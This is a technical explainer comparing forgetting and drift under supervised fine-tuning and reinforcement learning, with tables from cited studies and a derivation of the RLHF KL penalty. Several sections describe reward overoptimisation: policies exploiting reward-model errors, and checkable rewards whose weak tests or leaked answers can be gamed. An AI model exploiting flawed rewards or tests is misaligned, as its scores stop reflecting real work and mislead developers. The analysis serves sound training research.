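Harmon and colleagues applied their counting method to published reasoning models that other groups had trained with SFT. All figures are percentages of questions, corrected for guessing.

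| Trained model | Training data | Known before | Lost | Gained | Known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 8B | Maths | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 | 21.1 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Code | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 | 46.5 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 14B | Code | 72.1 | 14.9 | 5.8 | 59.0 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | Mixed reasoning | 62.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 62.8 |
| s1.1 7B | Small reasoning set | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 63.5 |

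The starting models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, except for OpenMath2, whose starting scores are those of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The gains and losses don't add up exactly to the change in the share of questions a model could answer without guessing, because the correction for guessing magnifies differences in accuracy. On a four-option test, a 10-point fall in accuracy corresponds to a 13-point fall in that share.

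OpenMath2 lost more than half of its starting model's knowledge. OpenThinker3 lost about a seventh but gained slightly more elsewhere, so its total score almost stayed the same. Its score rose from 52.5% to 66.6% on a group of general knowledge questions and fell from 45.3% to 23.3% on a group labelled "culture".

Models trained on narrow datasets lost the most general ability, and Harmon and colleagues suggest that a mix of domains helps. But they found no single factor that explained all the results. Different groups trained these models, with different data, amounts of training and learning rates, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of narrow data from that of long training or a high learning rate.

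Some other published figures are too doubtful to use. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports large losses for 20 models, ten of them closed models such as Claude Fable 5. The paper describes the same training settings for all 20, although outsiders can't train the weights of a closed model. It also describes the learning rate, in a single sentence, as both constant and decaying along a cosine curve.

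### When a change of format looks like lost knowledge

The largest losses come from very narrow tasks. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 examples of a single task for two passes. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. One task was to sort contract clauses into ten categories, another was to identify which of seven types of request a user was making to a voice assistant, and a third was to answer questions about a passage that required counting or arithmetic.

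They then ran 15 general tests. In twelve, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, and in the other three it writes out the solution to a maths or programming problem. The averages below are calculated from the scores on the individual tests.

| Starting model | Training task | Twelve fixed-answer tests | Three written-solution tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| | Contract clauses | 61.3 | 18.1 |
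| | Voice requests | 57.6 | 0.6 |
| | Passage questions | 66.9 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.7 | 34.7 |
| | Contract clauses | 52.6 | 0.0 |
| | Voice requests | 52.9 | 4.5 |
| | Passage questions | 59.9 | 12.9 |

On the fixed-answer tests, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to the available answers, so the model can't fail by replying in the wrong form. On the other tests, the model has to write the solution itself. A model fine-tuned only to produce short labels may well answer a maths problem with a short label, or stop after a few words. This would explain why Qwen's score on the maths test fell from 39.3 to 0.0 after training on voice requests, while its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 79.8 to 75.1.

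Results from the repair method that Tang and colleagues propose support this explanation. The method keeps the fine-tuned weights frozen and uses a side network about 0.13% of the model's size to add a correction to the final hidden state. This raised Qwen's maths score after training on voice requests from 0.0 to 35.8. The researchers had trained the repair system on general examples that included maths problems, but so small a network could hardly have supplied the mathematical ability itself. The repair worked less well on Llama, whose maths score after training on passage questions rose only from 0.0 to 8.2, compared with 19.9 for the base model. The change of format may therefore not fully explain Llama's drop in score.

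Fixed answers don't fully solve the problem either. After training on passage questions, Llama's MMLU score fell from 64.0 to 33.2, not far above chance, but its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, went from 54.7 to 55.2. The standard evaluation software that Tang and colleagues used scores MMLU by the letter the model chooses, and ARC-Challenge by comparing the full wording of the answers. The model seems more likely to have become worse at matching answers to letters than to have forgotten most of what MMLU covers but no school science.

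Harmon and colleagues found similar failures when they read the outputs of models trained on code reasoning. When the options were numbers, a model might reply with the number instead of the letter the prompt asked for. Other models put their answers inside Python code. Some of the losses in the table of reasoning models therefore come from answers in the wrong format, but it is impossible to tell how many from the scores alone.

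Another weakness of comparing base and instruction-tuned models is that the test usually changes along with the model. Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few worked examples to teach them the format, but gave instruction-tuned models only the question. Compared with the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the instruction-tuned version lost 25.3% of the answers in the "culture" group and gained 3.9%. The missing examples may account for some of the drop, and the group contains only two tasks, judging whether statements about sport are plausible and recommending films. In maths, the same comparison shows a gain of 19.3%, but the instruction-tuned model could reason step by step on the MMLU questions in this group, while the base model had to answer at once.

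A worked example in the prompt can restore a lost format but not a lost fact, so the two need different remedies. Testing the models with and without worked examples, and reading some of the failed answers, is an easy way to tell them apart.

### Repeated passes and overfitting

Besides weakening abilities outside the training task, fine-tuning can hurt performance on the task itself through overfitting. Repeated passes over the same data make this more likely. The usual sign is a rising validation loss, which is the loss on examples the developer kept out of training.

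A model's replies can improve even while its validation loss rises. When OpenAI developed InstructGPT, the validation loss of its SFT models began to rise after one pass over the data, but human ratings of their replies kept improving with further passes.

These two results are compatible because the loss depends heavily on how confident the model is when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers ten unseen questions. Early in training, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on seven of them and 0.3 on the other three, where it prefers a wrong answer. It gets seven right, and its average loss is 0.72. After more passes, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions and 0.0001 on the last. It gets nine right, but its average loss has risen to 0.97, almost all of it from the one confident mistake.

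With longer replies, validation loss can be high even when a person would be happy with the model's reply. The loss measures the probability of one reference reply, word for word, so it will be high for a model that has settled on a different but equally good wording. A developer who stops training as soon as validation loss rises may therefore stop too early.

Continued training has drawbacks that ratings of single replies don't reveal, including less varied replies. In the three-answer example, ten samples from the starting model would include both A and B more than 99% of the time. If repeated passes on answer C raise its probability to 0.98, all ten samples will be C about 82% of the time. Someone who samples several solutions in the hope that one works then loses most of the benefit of doing so.

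Narrow training can also leave a model overconfident. Prashant and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct how confident it was in its TruthfulQA answers before and after it learned about the invented authors. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), rose by 14.7 points, where higher is worse. Lower accuracy could explain most of this. If a model always claimed 90% confidence and its accuracy fell by 13.9 points, its Brier score would rise by about 11 points. The fine-tuned model was less accurate but not correspondingly less confident.

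Memorisation is sometimes the goal of training. The model trained on the invented authors was meant to memorise facts about them, since no model could work out an invented author's birthplace from other examples. Prashant and colleagues therefore tested it with reworded questions and several wrong answers to choose from. Its higher accuracy on these questions shows that it had learned more than the wording of the training questions. This doesn't show that it would do better on authors it had never seen, but the task didn't require that. A model trained to sort contract clauses must handle new ones, so the same degree of memorisation could make it useless.

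## Why does reinforcement learning from human feedback penalise drift?

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) after SFT. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labellers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model to score the preferred replies higher. The language model then wrote new replies, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made the high-scoring ones more likely.

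The reward model predicted the choices of labellers whose data it hadn't trained on only about 70% of the time, and labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A language model trained only to maximise the reward model's score would also exploit its mistakes, which is the main reason RLHF penalises drift.

### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt, RLHF maximises:

objective = average of r(y) over the policy's replies − β × KL(policy||reference)

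In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, and r(y) is the reward for reply y. The reference model is a frozen copy from an earlier stage, and β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of drift. In practice, the software samples a reply, computes each token's probability under both models and, for each token, subtracts β × ln(policy probability / reference probability) from the reward. A token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.001 under the reference lowers the reward by about 6.2β.

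It is possible to work out exactly which distribution maximises this. Written as one sum, the objective is:

objective = Σ policy(y) × [ r(y) − β ln( policy(y) / reference(y) ) ]

Now define a target distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by Z, the number that makes the results add up to 1:

target(y) = reference(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the sum gives:

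objective = β ln Z − β KL(policy||target)

The policy doesn't affect Z, so the best policy is the one with no divergence from the target, which is the target itself.

In the three-answer example, the wrong answer A starts at 0.5 and the right answers B and C at 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose the reward is 1 for B and C and 0 for A. With β = 1, the optimum gives A 0.27, B 0.58 and C 0.15. Smaller values of β remove more of A:

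| β | A | B | C | KL(policy‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.420 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.585 | 0.146 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.786 | 0.196 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.69 |

B and C keep their four-to-one ratio in every row because they have the same reward and so the same multiplier. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the distribution that removes A with the least possible drift, 0.69 nats. But at β = 0, every split between B and C is equally optimal because each earns the full reward. This includes putting everything on C, which is 2.30 nats from the starting distribution.

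The values of β used in practice are much smaller. InstructGPT's default was 0.02, so one extra point of reward justifies making a reply e⁵⁰ times as likely. Over a 400-token reply, though, that factor averages only 0.125 nats per token. The right β also depends on the scale of the rewards. According to Lambert, the first team to apply RLHF to language models varied β during training. They set a target for the KL, and a controller raised or lowered β by up to 2% per update to stay near it. Most developers who still use the penalty now pick a small constant β.

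### Keeping replies where the reward model is reliable

The example can be extended with a fourth answer, D, which is nonsense. The reference model produces D once in a million samples, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 5. Without a penalty, the best policy always answers D. With a penalty, it answers D less than 0.01% of the time at β = 1 but 99.9% of the time at β = 0.2, and D becomes more likely than the right answers once β falls below about 0.3. The penalty therefore protects against an error in the reward model only if β is large enough relative to the error, and it works best on replies that the reference model would hardly ever write.

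*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), measured how this goes wrong in practice. Human judgements cost too much for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies.

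The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b ln d), where d = √KL(policy||start)

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gold score is back where it began at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

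Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to replies that fall outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, for example, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers long after this stops helping. Larger proxies delayed the decline and raised the peak. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use them to calculate how much drift a given dataset allows.

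An amount of drift that is safe for one training method may also be wrong for another. A simple alternative to reinforcement learning is to sample n replies and keep the one with the highest score, which moves the output distribution by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats of KL. Even choosing the best of 60,000 replies moves it only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also began to fall at a higher KL. Some of a policy's movement may be unrelated to the reward but still add to the KL.

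The same rise and fall occurs in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve probably doesn't mean much.

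When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β in their 2022 experiments, they found, surprisingly, that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They compare its effect to stopping early, and warn that the result could be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, which slows its drift from the starting model even at β = 0.

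Ouyang and colleagues, working with the same kind of models and prompts, found that β did affect human ratings, which were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The two results can both be right. The researchers with a gold reward model could see the peak and compare policies at the same distance, whereas a run of fixed length without a penalty may go past the peak. Developers who rely on human ratings can't check them at every step, so a penalty is still useful even if it only keeps the policy from going past the peak.

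### Collapse onto a single reply

Even with a perfect reward model, unpenalised training would overreact to small differences in reward. Suppose B really is slightly better than C and gets a reward of 1.01 instead of 1. Without a penalty, the best policy always answers B. With β = 1, the ratio of B's probability to C's rises only from 4 to 4.04.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty's real purpose is to prevent this collapse. In their reading, the reference model is a prior over texts, describing how plausible each one is before the reward is considered. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior, the prior updated on that evidence. In the example with β = 1, the reward is evidence that favours B and C over A by a factor of e.

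This also explains how the penalty keeps text fluent. A reward for avoiding offensive language is just as high for a string of random harmless words as for a good sentence. The reference model gives the random string a very low probability, so its posterior probability is very low too. Korbak and colleagues cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising a reward led to repetitive or less fluent text.

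Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for letting a model settle on one reply, such as the best summary or translation of a given document. But they argue that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that some methods get better answers by sampling several and comparing them. A developer who wants variety could instead reward it directly. The penalty preserves the reference model's mix of replies, in which one right answer may be four times as common as another for no good reason. Whether that mix is worth preserving depends on how good the reference model is.

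As its authors acknowledge, the Bayesian reading offers little help with choosing β and doesn't explain why reward in RLHF runs grows roughly with the square root of the KL. It does clarify what the objective aims for, which is where RLHF differs most from SFT.

### Why the penalty means something different in SFT

With the penalty, RLHF minimises KL(policy||target), where the target combines the reference model with the reward. Without the penalty, the optimum may be a policy that always gives the same reply. SFT doesn't need a reference model to define its target, because its optimum is the data distribution, which is usually what the developer wants.

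SFT also has no scorer for the model to exploit. The model will learn to copy any mistakes in the training examples, but training never rewards it for a strange reply that appears nowhere in the data. SFT therefore avoids the main danger that the penalty guards against in RLHF.

A penalty added to SFT limits how closely the model fits texts that the developer chose as correct, whereas the penalty in RLHF limits how far the policy moves to raise an unreliable score. For example, if the starting model gives answer C a probability of 0.1 and every SFT example gives answer C, the cross-entropy loss pushes that probability towards 1 while the penalty pulls it back towards 0.1.

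The contrast between SFT and RLHF is weaker when a dataset has one reply per prompt, because SFT then makes other good replies less likely, much as a collapsing policy does. The drift penalty could preserve some of those replies, but only by making the model fit the examples less closely.

### What the penalty failed to protect in InstructGPT

The reference in RLHF is often the model after SFT, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The penalty is then zero when reinforcement learning begins, however far SFT has moved the model from its base, so it can limit further drift but can't undo the drift that SFT caused. If SFT has raised C from 0.1 to 0.98, for example, the penalty discourages moving C away from 0.98.

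InstructGPT shows how much ability a model can lose in fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3, their base model, with its fine-tuned versions on public tests. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. The table shows how the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters, scored with and without worked examples in the prompt.

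| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, without | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Despite the penalty, RLHF lowered the score on SQuADv2 by 18 points when the prompt included examples. On DROP without examples, by contrast, the SFT model had already lost most of what the RLHF model lost. Comparing the SFT and RLHF scores gives only an approximate picture, because the RLHF runs didn't start from the SFT model in the table. That model had made 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the RLHF runs started from one that had made two, with some pretraining text mixed in.

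The remedy was to keep training on some pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The team added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for giving this text a high probability:

γ × average of ln policy(x) over pretraining texts x

This is a form of replay, which mixes old data into new training. It recovered nearly all of the losses on the two reading tests when the prompt included examples, and labellers liked the replies about as much as before. But the DROP score without examples was still more than 12 points below GPT-3's, and the extra text roughly doubled the training time.

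Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty. For their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, they made GPT-3 the reference instead of the SFT model, so that the penalty pulled the policy back towards the base model. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the default, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. With pretraining text, they found a value of γ that reversed the drops in score with little loss of reward.

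The likely reason is that the penalty acts only on replies to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which are much less varied than pretraining text. These prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted things like stories, brainstorming and open-ended answers. In a similar set of prompts that the team had sorted by type, only 4.5% asked for an answer from a given text or for information extracted from one. The penalty could therefore keep the policy close to GPT-3 on requests for stories while its reading comprehension got worse.

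The pretraining text protected abilities that the customers' prompts rarely exercised. The penalty still mattered for the quality of the replies, since the team had to tune its coefficient β carefully even with the pretraining text included.

### Why many recipes now drop the penalty

Much of today's reinforcement learning doesn't use a reward model. For a maths problem, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, and for a programming task it can run tests on the code. Such a program isn't trained on data, so it has no training range for the policy to leave. Lambert considers these checkable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation and says this is why the penalty now plays a smaller role. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) reports that β = 0 is common for checkable tasks and that the penalty is of most interest where the policy could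 exploit the reward. The division isn't strict, since the paper also lists large recipes that kept the penalty, including the one for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model.

The penalty also has a drawback when the reward is trustworthy, because the policy may have to move far from the reference to get better at hard problems. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the penalty was undoing what the model had learned. During the second stage of training, it pulled the policy back so strongly that the policy's KL divergence from the reference fell rapidly towards zero.

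*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, states that the team removed the penalty from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference model.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, trained small open models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with a reward that depended only on the outcome. Lambert, who worked on the project, says that a small drift penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses no drift penalty (β = 0). Runs often failed after about 300 steps, and the team dealt with this in other ways, such as using higher numerical precision in the last layer and more attempts per task. Making the software that ran the tasks more reliable could also let a run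 that would have collapsed at 300 steps continue smoothly to 1,000.

Their 9-billion-parameter model also improved on tasks outside its training set. For example, its score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 72% to 93%. This is good evidence that dropping the penalty didn't ruin the model, but maths and programming are close to the tasks it was trained on. These tests wouldn't detect a loss of ability in history or translation.

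Checkable rewards can also be exploited. Ivison and colleagues used another language model to inspect their automatically generated tasks. It flagged 76% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 11% as giving away the answer. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score on one terminal benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%. Flawed rewards remain a concern, but a developer can fix a bad test directly, which is much harder to do with a learned reward model.

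Training without the penalty seems to be stable in some setups but not others. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems with automatic tests. With a fixed penalty, the reward levelled off early, but without one it climbed and then suddenly collapsed while the KL shot up. Mittal and colleagues trained the same model on maths problems without a penalty and saw no collapse. After 500 steps it scored 51.5% on a standard maths test, the same as at the checkpoint chosen by early stopping. The two studies used different tasks and different algorithms, so it isn't clear which explains the different results.

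Many newer recipes limit drift from the model that generated the replies, rather than from the model that training started with. In training for long tasks, one system generates the replies while another computes the updates. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because of rounding, or because the first system is running slightly older weights. Over dozens of turns these differences add up, and the policy ends up learning from text it would no longer write. The reasoning stage of GLM-5's training therefore ignores any token whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. Ivison and colleagues use a similar mask.

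*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a KL penalty can be essential. In its experiments with rare rewards, removing the penalty made the error grow during training instead of shrinking. But those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the recent copy of the model that had generated the data. Such a penalty keeps each step small but doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model.

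*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an objective without a drift penalty (β = 0) or any other link to the starting model as "opening the door to catastrophic forgetting". Reinforcement learning tends to drift less than SFT even without a penalty, which may be why so many developers accept the risk. The GLM-5 team found that training in successive stages eroded skills from earlier ones. They added a final stage in which the model answers prompts from those earlier stages. Each token's signal is ln(teacher / model), where the teacher is the checkpoint from the end of the stage that the prompt came from. Averaged over the model's own replies, this signal is −KL(model||teacher), so it in effect restores the drift penalty, with a separate reference model and set of prompts for each skill.

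## Does reinforcement learning drift less even without a penalty?

In most direct comparisons, reinforcement learning without a drift penalty moves a model less than SFT does and preserves more of its general ability for the same improvement on the new task. The most likely reason is that it trains on replies the model already gives. But the theory behind this explanation rests on strong assumptions, and in some settings reinforcement learning also causes forgetting.

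### A comparison at equal performance

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The reward was 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, with no KL term. The SFT runs used the same prompts with fixed replies. For the maths problems, DeepSeek R1 answered each one up to 16 times, and the researchers kept one reply with the right final answer.

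The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. A single run of each method would not have been enough, because a gentle SFT run forgets little but also learns little. The learning rates mostly overlapped (1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for reinforcement learning, up to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT), so smaller steps are unlikely to explain the result.

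Six tests, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems), measured the models' old abilities. These scores barely changed as reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task, but they fell with SFT on all three tasks. The fall was steepest for maths, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a large loss of old ability. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old ability at modest accuracy on the new task, but lost it quickly as accuracy rose further. SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

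Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal representations less than SFT did. Shenfeld and colleagues fed the models random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the training tasks, and checked whether paragraphs with similar hidden states before training still had similar ones afterwards. On a scale where 1 means no change, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

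### How large the gap can be

Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following explicit instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used only correct replies from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the results for the two largest models, in percentage points. "Lost" is the average fall in accuracy on tasks the model wasn't trained on, which also included maths problems and two safety datasets. A negative number means an improvement.

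| Starting model | New task | SFT gained | SFT lost | GRPO gained | GRPO lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Some of the SFT losses probably come from changes in answer format. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat replies with GPT-4's, Llama's win rate fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. The model more likely started to answer everything like a number puzzle than lost all ability to hold a conversation. Reinforcement learning on the same puzzles left the win rate at 42.0%, so it avoided this kind of damage too.

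The reinforcement learning models had also drifted far less. For the two smallest models, the researchers estimated KL(start||new) on 100 examples from the new task. After training on IFEval, the KL for Llama-3.2-1B was 61.1 with SFT and 2.6 with GRPO. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, it was 846.6 with SFT and 34.9 with GRPO. These figures appear to be totals over whole replies, which would explain why they are so large.

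These GRPO runs had a drift penalty (β = 0.05), so they can't show on their own whether reinforcement learning drifts less without one. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated them with β = 0. The trade-off between gains and losses stayed about the same for every combination of model and task except the Llama models trained on IFEval. They don't explain the exception, but the table shows that GRPO also caused the most forgetting there, even with the penalty. Together with Shenfeld and colleagues' runs, which never had a penalty, these results make it unlikely that the penalty is the main reason models forget less with reinforcement learning.

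### The model's own replies, or its mistakes?

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in who writes the replies, and also in what happens to wrong ones. GRPO makes wrong replies less likely, while SFT never sees any. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by training on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Learns from right replies only | Also learns from wrong replies |
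|---|---|---|
| The model's own current replies | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Replies fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples replies from the current model and trains only on the correct ones, which amounts to SFT on the model's own correct replies. SimPO trains on pairs, in this case a reply from the SFT data and a wrong reply from another model. 1–0 Reinforce kept old abilities about as well as GRPO did, while SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. The drift followed the same pattern. Using on-policy replies therefore reduced forgetting and drift, and learning from wrong replies made little difference.

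In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles images as well as text, on seven tasks in turn. SFT lowered its score on MMMU, a broad exam with images, from 52.1% to 40.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 54.2%. Their SFT learning rate was ten times the one for reinforcement learning, so the size of this gap is hard to interpret. They first offered a different explanation for the gap, crediting the advantage estimator, the part of the algorithm that compares each reply's reward with a baseline such as the group's average.

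Chen and colleagues tested this with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without such an estimator. Models trained with it on MMLU and Countdown learned less than with GRPO in all four cases but, as with GRPO, forgot nothing. When trained on IFEval, Llama lost 7.7 points on other tasks with REINFORCE, compared with 3.4 with GRPO, for about the same gain. Qwen lost 2.9 points instead of 0.2 and gained only a third as much. So most of the protection against forgetting doesn't depend on the estimator, though the estimator seems to help on some tasks.

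In a 2026 revision, Lai and colleagues instead credit a kind of automatic selection. If all the replies in a group earn the same reward, none is better than average, and GRPO makes no update from that prompt. If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, all eight replies in a group will be wrong 92% of the time. Questions far beyond the model's ability therefore hardly change it. In SFT, by contrast, the largest updates come from replies that the model would almost never write.

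This account is compatible with the one based on on-policy data, because any method that learns only from the model's own correct replies will skip the questions that the model never answers correctly. The 2025 paper *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* also attributes the difference in forgetting more to the data than to the algorithm. It reports that SFT forgets less when it trains on the kind of replies that reinforcement learning would sample.

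### Why filtering the model's own answers keeps it close

The three-answer example shows why on-policy training tends to stay near the start. If we sample from the starting model, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and discard the wrong answer A, 80% of what remains is B and 20% is C. This filtered distribution is the closest solution to the start, because the drift of any new model that gives only right answers splits into two parts:

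KL(new||start) = KL(new||filtered) + ln( 1 / start's probability of a right answer )

The second part equals the minimum, 0.69 nats, regardless of which right answers the new model prefers. The first part is zero only if the new model matches the filtered distribution. For a model trained only on C, the first part is 1.61 nats, so the total is 2.30 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues formalize this for training in repeated rounds, each of which filters the model's current answers and then fits the model to those that remain. They prove that the rounds converge to the policy with the smallest KL(new||start) among policies that the model can represent and that always answer correctly. The divergence they use to predict forgetting, KL(start||new), takes the two policies in the opposite order.

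The proof requires a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a model that gives every answer some probability. It also assumes that the model can represent a perfect solution. Strictly, these last two conditions conflict, because a model that gives every wrong answer some probability is never perfect, so the theorem is best read as describing a limit. Averaging the log-probabilities of any two policies the model can represent, then rescaling, must also give a policy it can represent. The paper acknowledges that neural networks generally don't satisfy this condition.

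A further condition matters more in practice. Each round must fit the filtered answers almost perfectly before the next round begins, whereas real training takes one small step and then samples again. For exact policy-gradient training, the push on each answer's logit is:

push on z_v = p_v × (reward of v − average reward)

The average reward at the start is 0.5, so the pushes compare as follows with those from SFT on answer C:

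| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| SFT on C | −0.50 | −0.40 | +0.90 |

Reinforcement learning raises both right answers, while SFT lowers B along with A. Reinforcement learning pushes B up four times as hard as C, however, which widens B's lead. Equal pushes would have kept the ratio of B to C at four to one. If training moves the three logits directly until A is down to 1%, B reaches about 0.96 and C falls to 0.03. With unlimited training, B's probability approaches 1, and the distance from the starting distribution approaches 0.92 nats. That is more than the minimum of 0.69 but far less than 2.30.

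*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general claim that without a KL penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. The paper's theory keeps a vanishingly small penalty, which is enough to preserve the original proportions among the valid strategies. Reinforcement learning is therefore sure to find the solution closest to the base model only if it has at least a tiny penalty.

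They also saw some narrowing in practice, after training Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems. On one programming question, the base model's 16 replies used three approaches, and eight of the replies used binary search. After training, all 16 replies used binary search. Across 240 questions in maths, science and programming, the average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's replies used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 replies to the same question. Sixteen samples can easily miss a rare approach, so these approaches weren't necessarily new to the model, but the result does show that training sometimes makes unlikely approaches more common.

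### One bell curve or two

According to an old argument, reinforcement learning should forget more than SFT. SFT minimises a forward KL, which heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something in the data, so the model spreads out over all of it. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL, which penalises a model for producing things the target lacks, so the model can settle on one part of the target and abandon the rest.

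Chen and colleagues used bell curves to test when this argument fails. Their target had an old mode centred at −3 and a new one at 3.5. Forward-KL training used samples from the new mode only, while reverse-KL training used the model's own. They measured forgetting as the fall in the model's overlap with the old mode, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model with a single bell curve could only reach the new mode by leaving the old one. By the time it had learned the new mode, its overlap with the old mode had fallen by 0.64 under the forward KL and by 0.70 under the reverse KL, as the old argument predicts. When the model had two bell curves, one near the old mode and a spare one at 0.5, the overlap fell by 0.12 under the forward KL, because training moved probability away from the old curve to cover the new data. Under the reverse KL, training moved the spare curve to the new mode and left the old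 curve almost unchanged.

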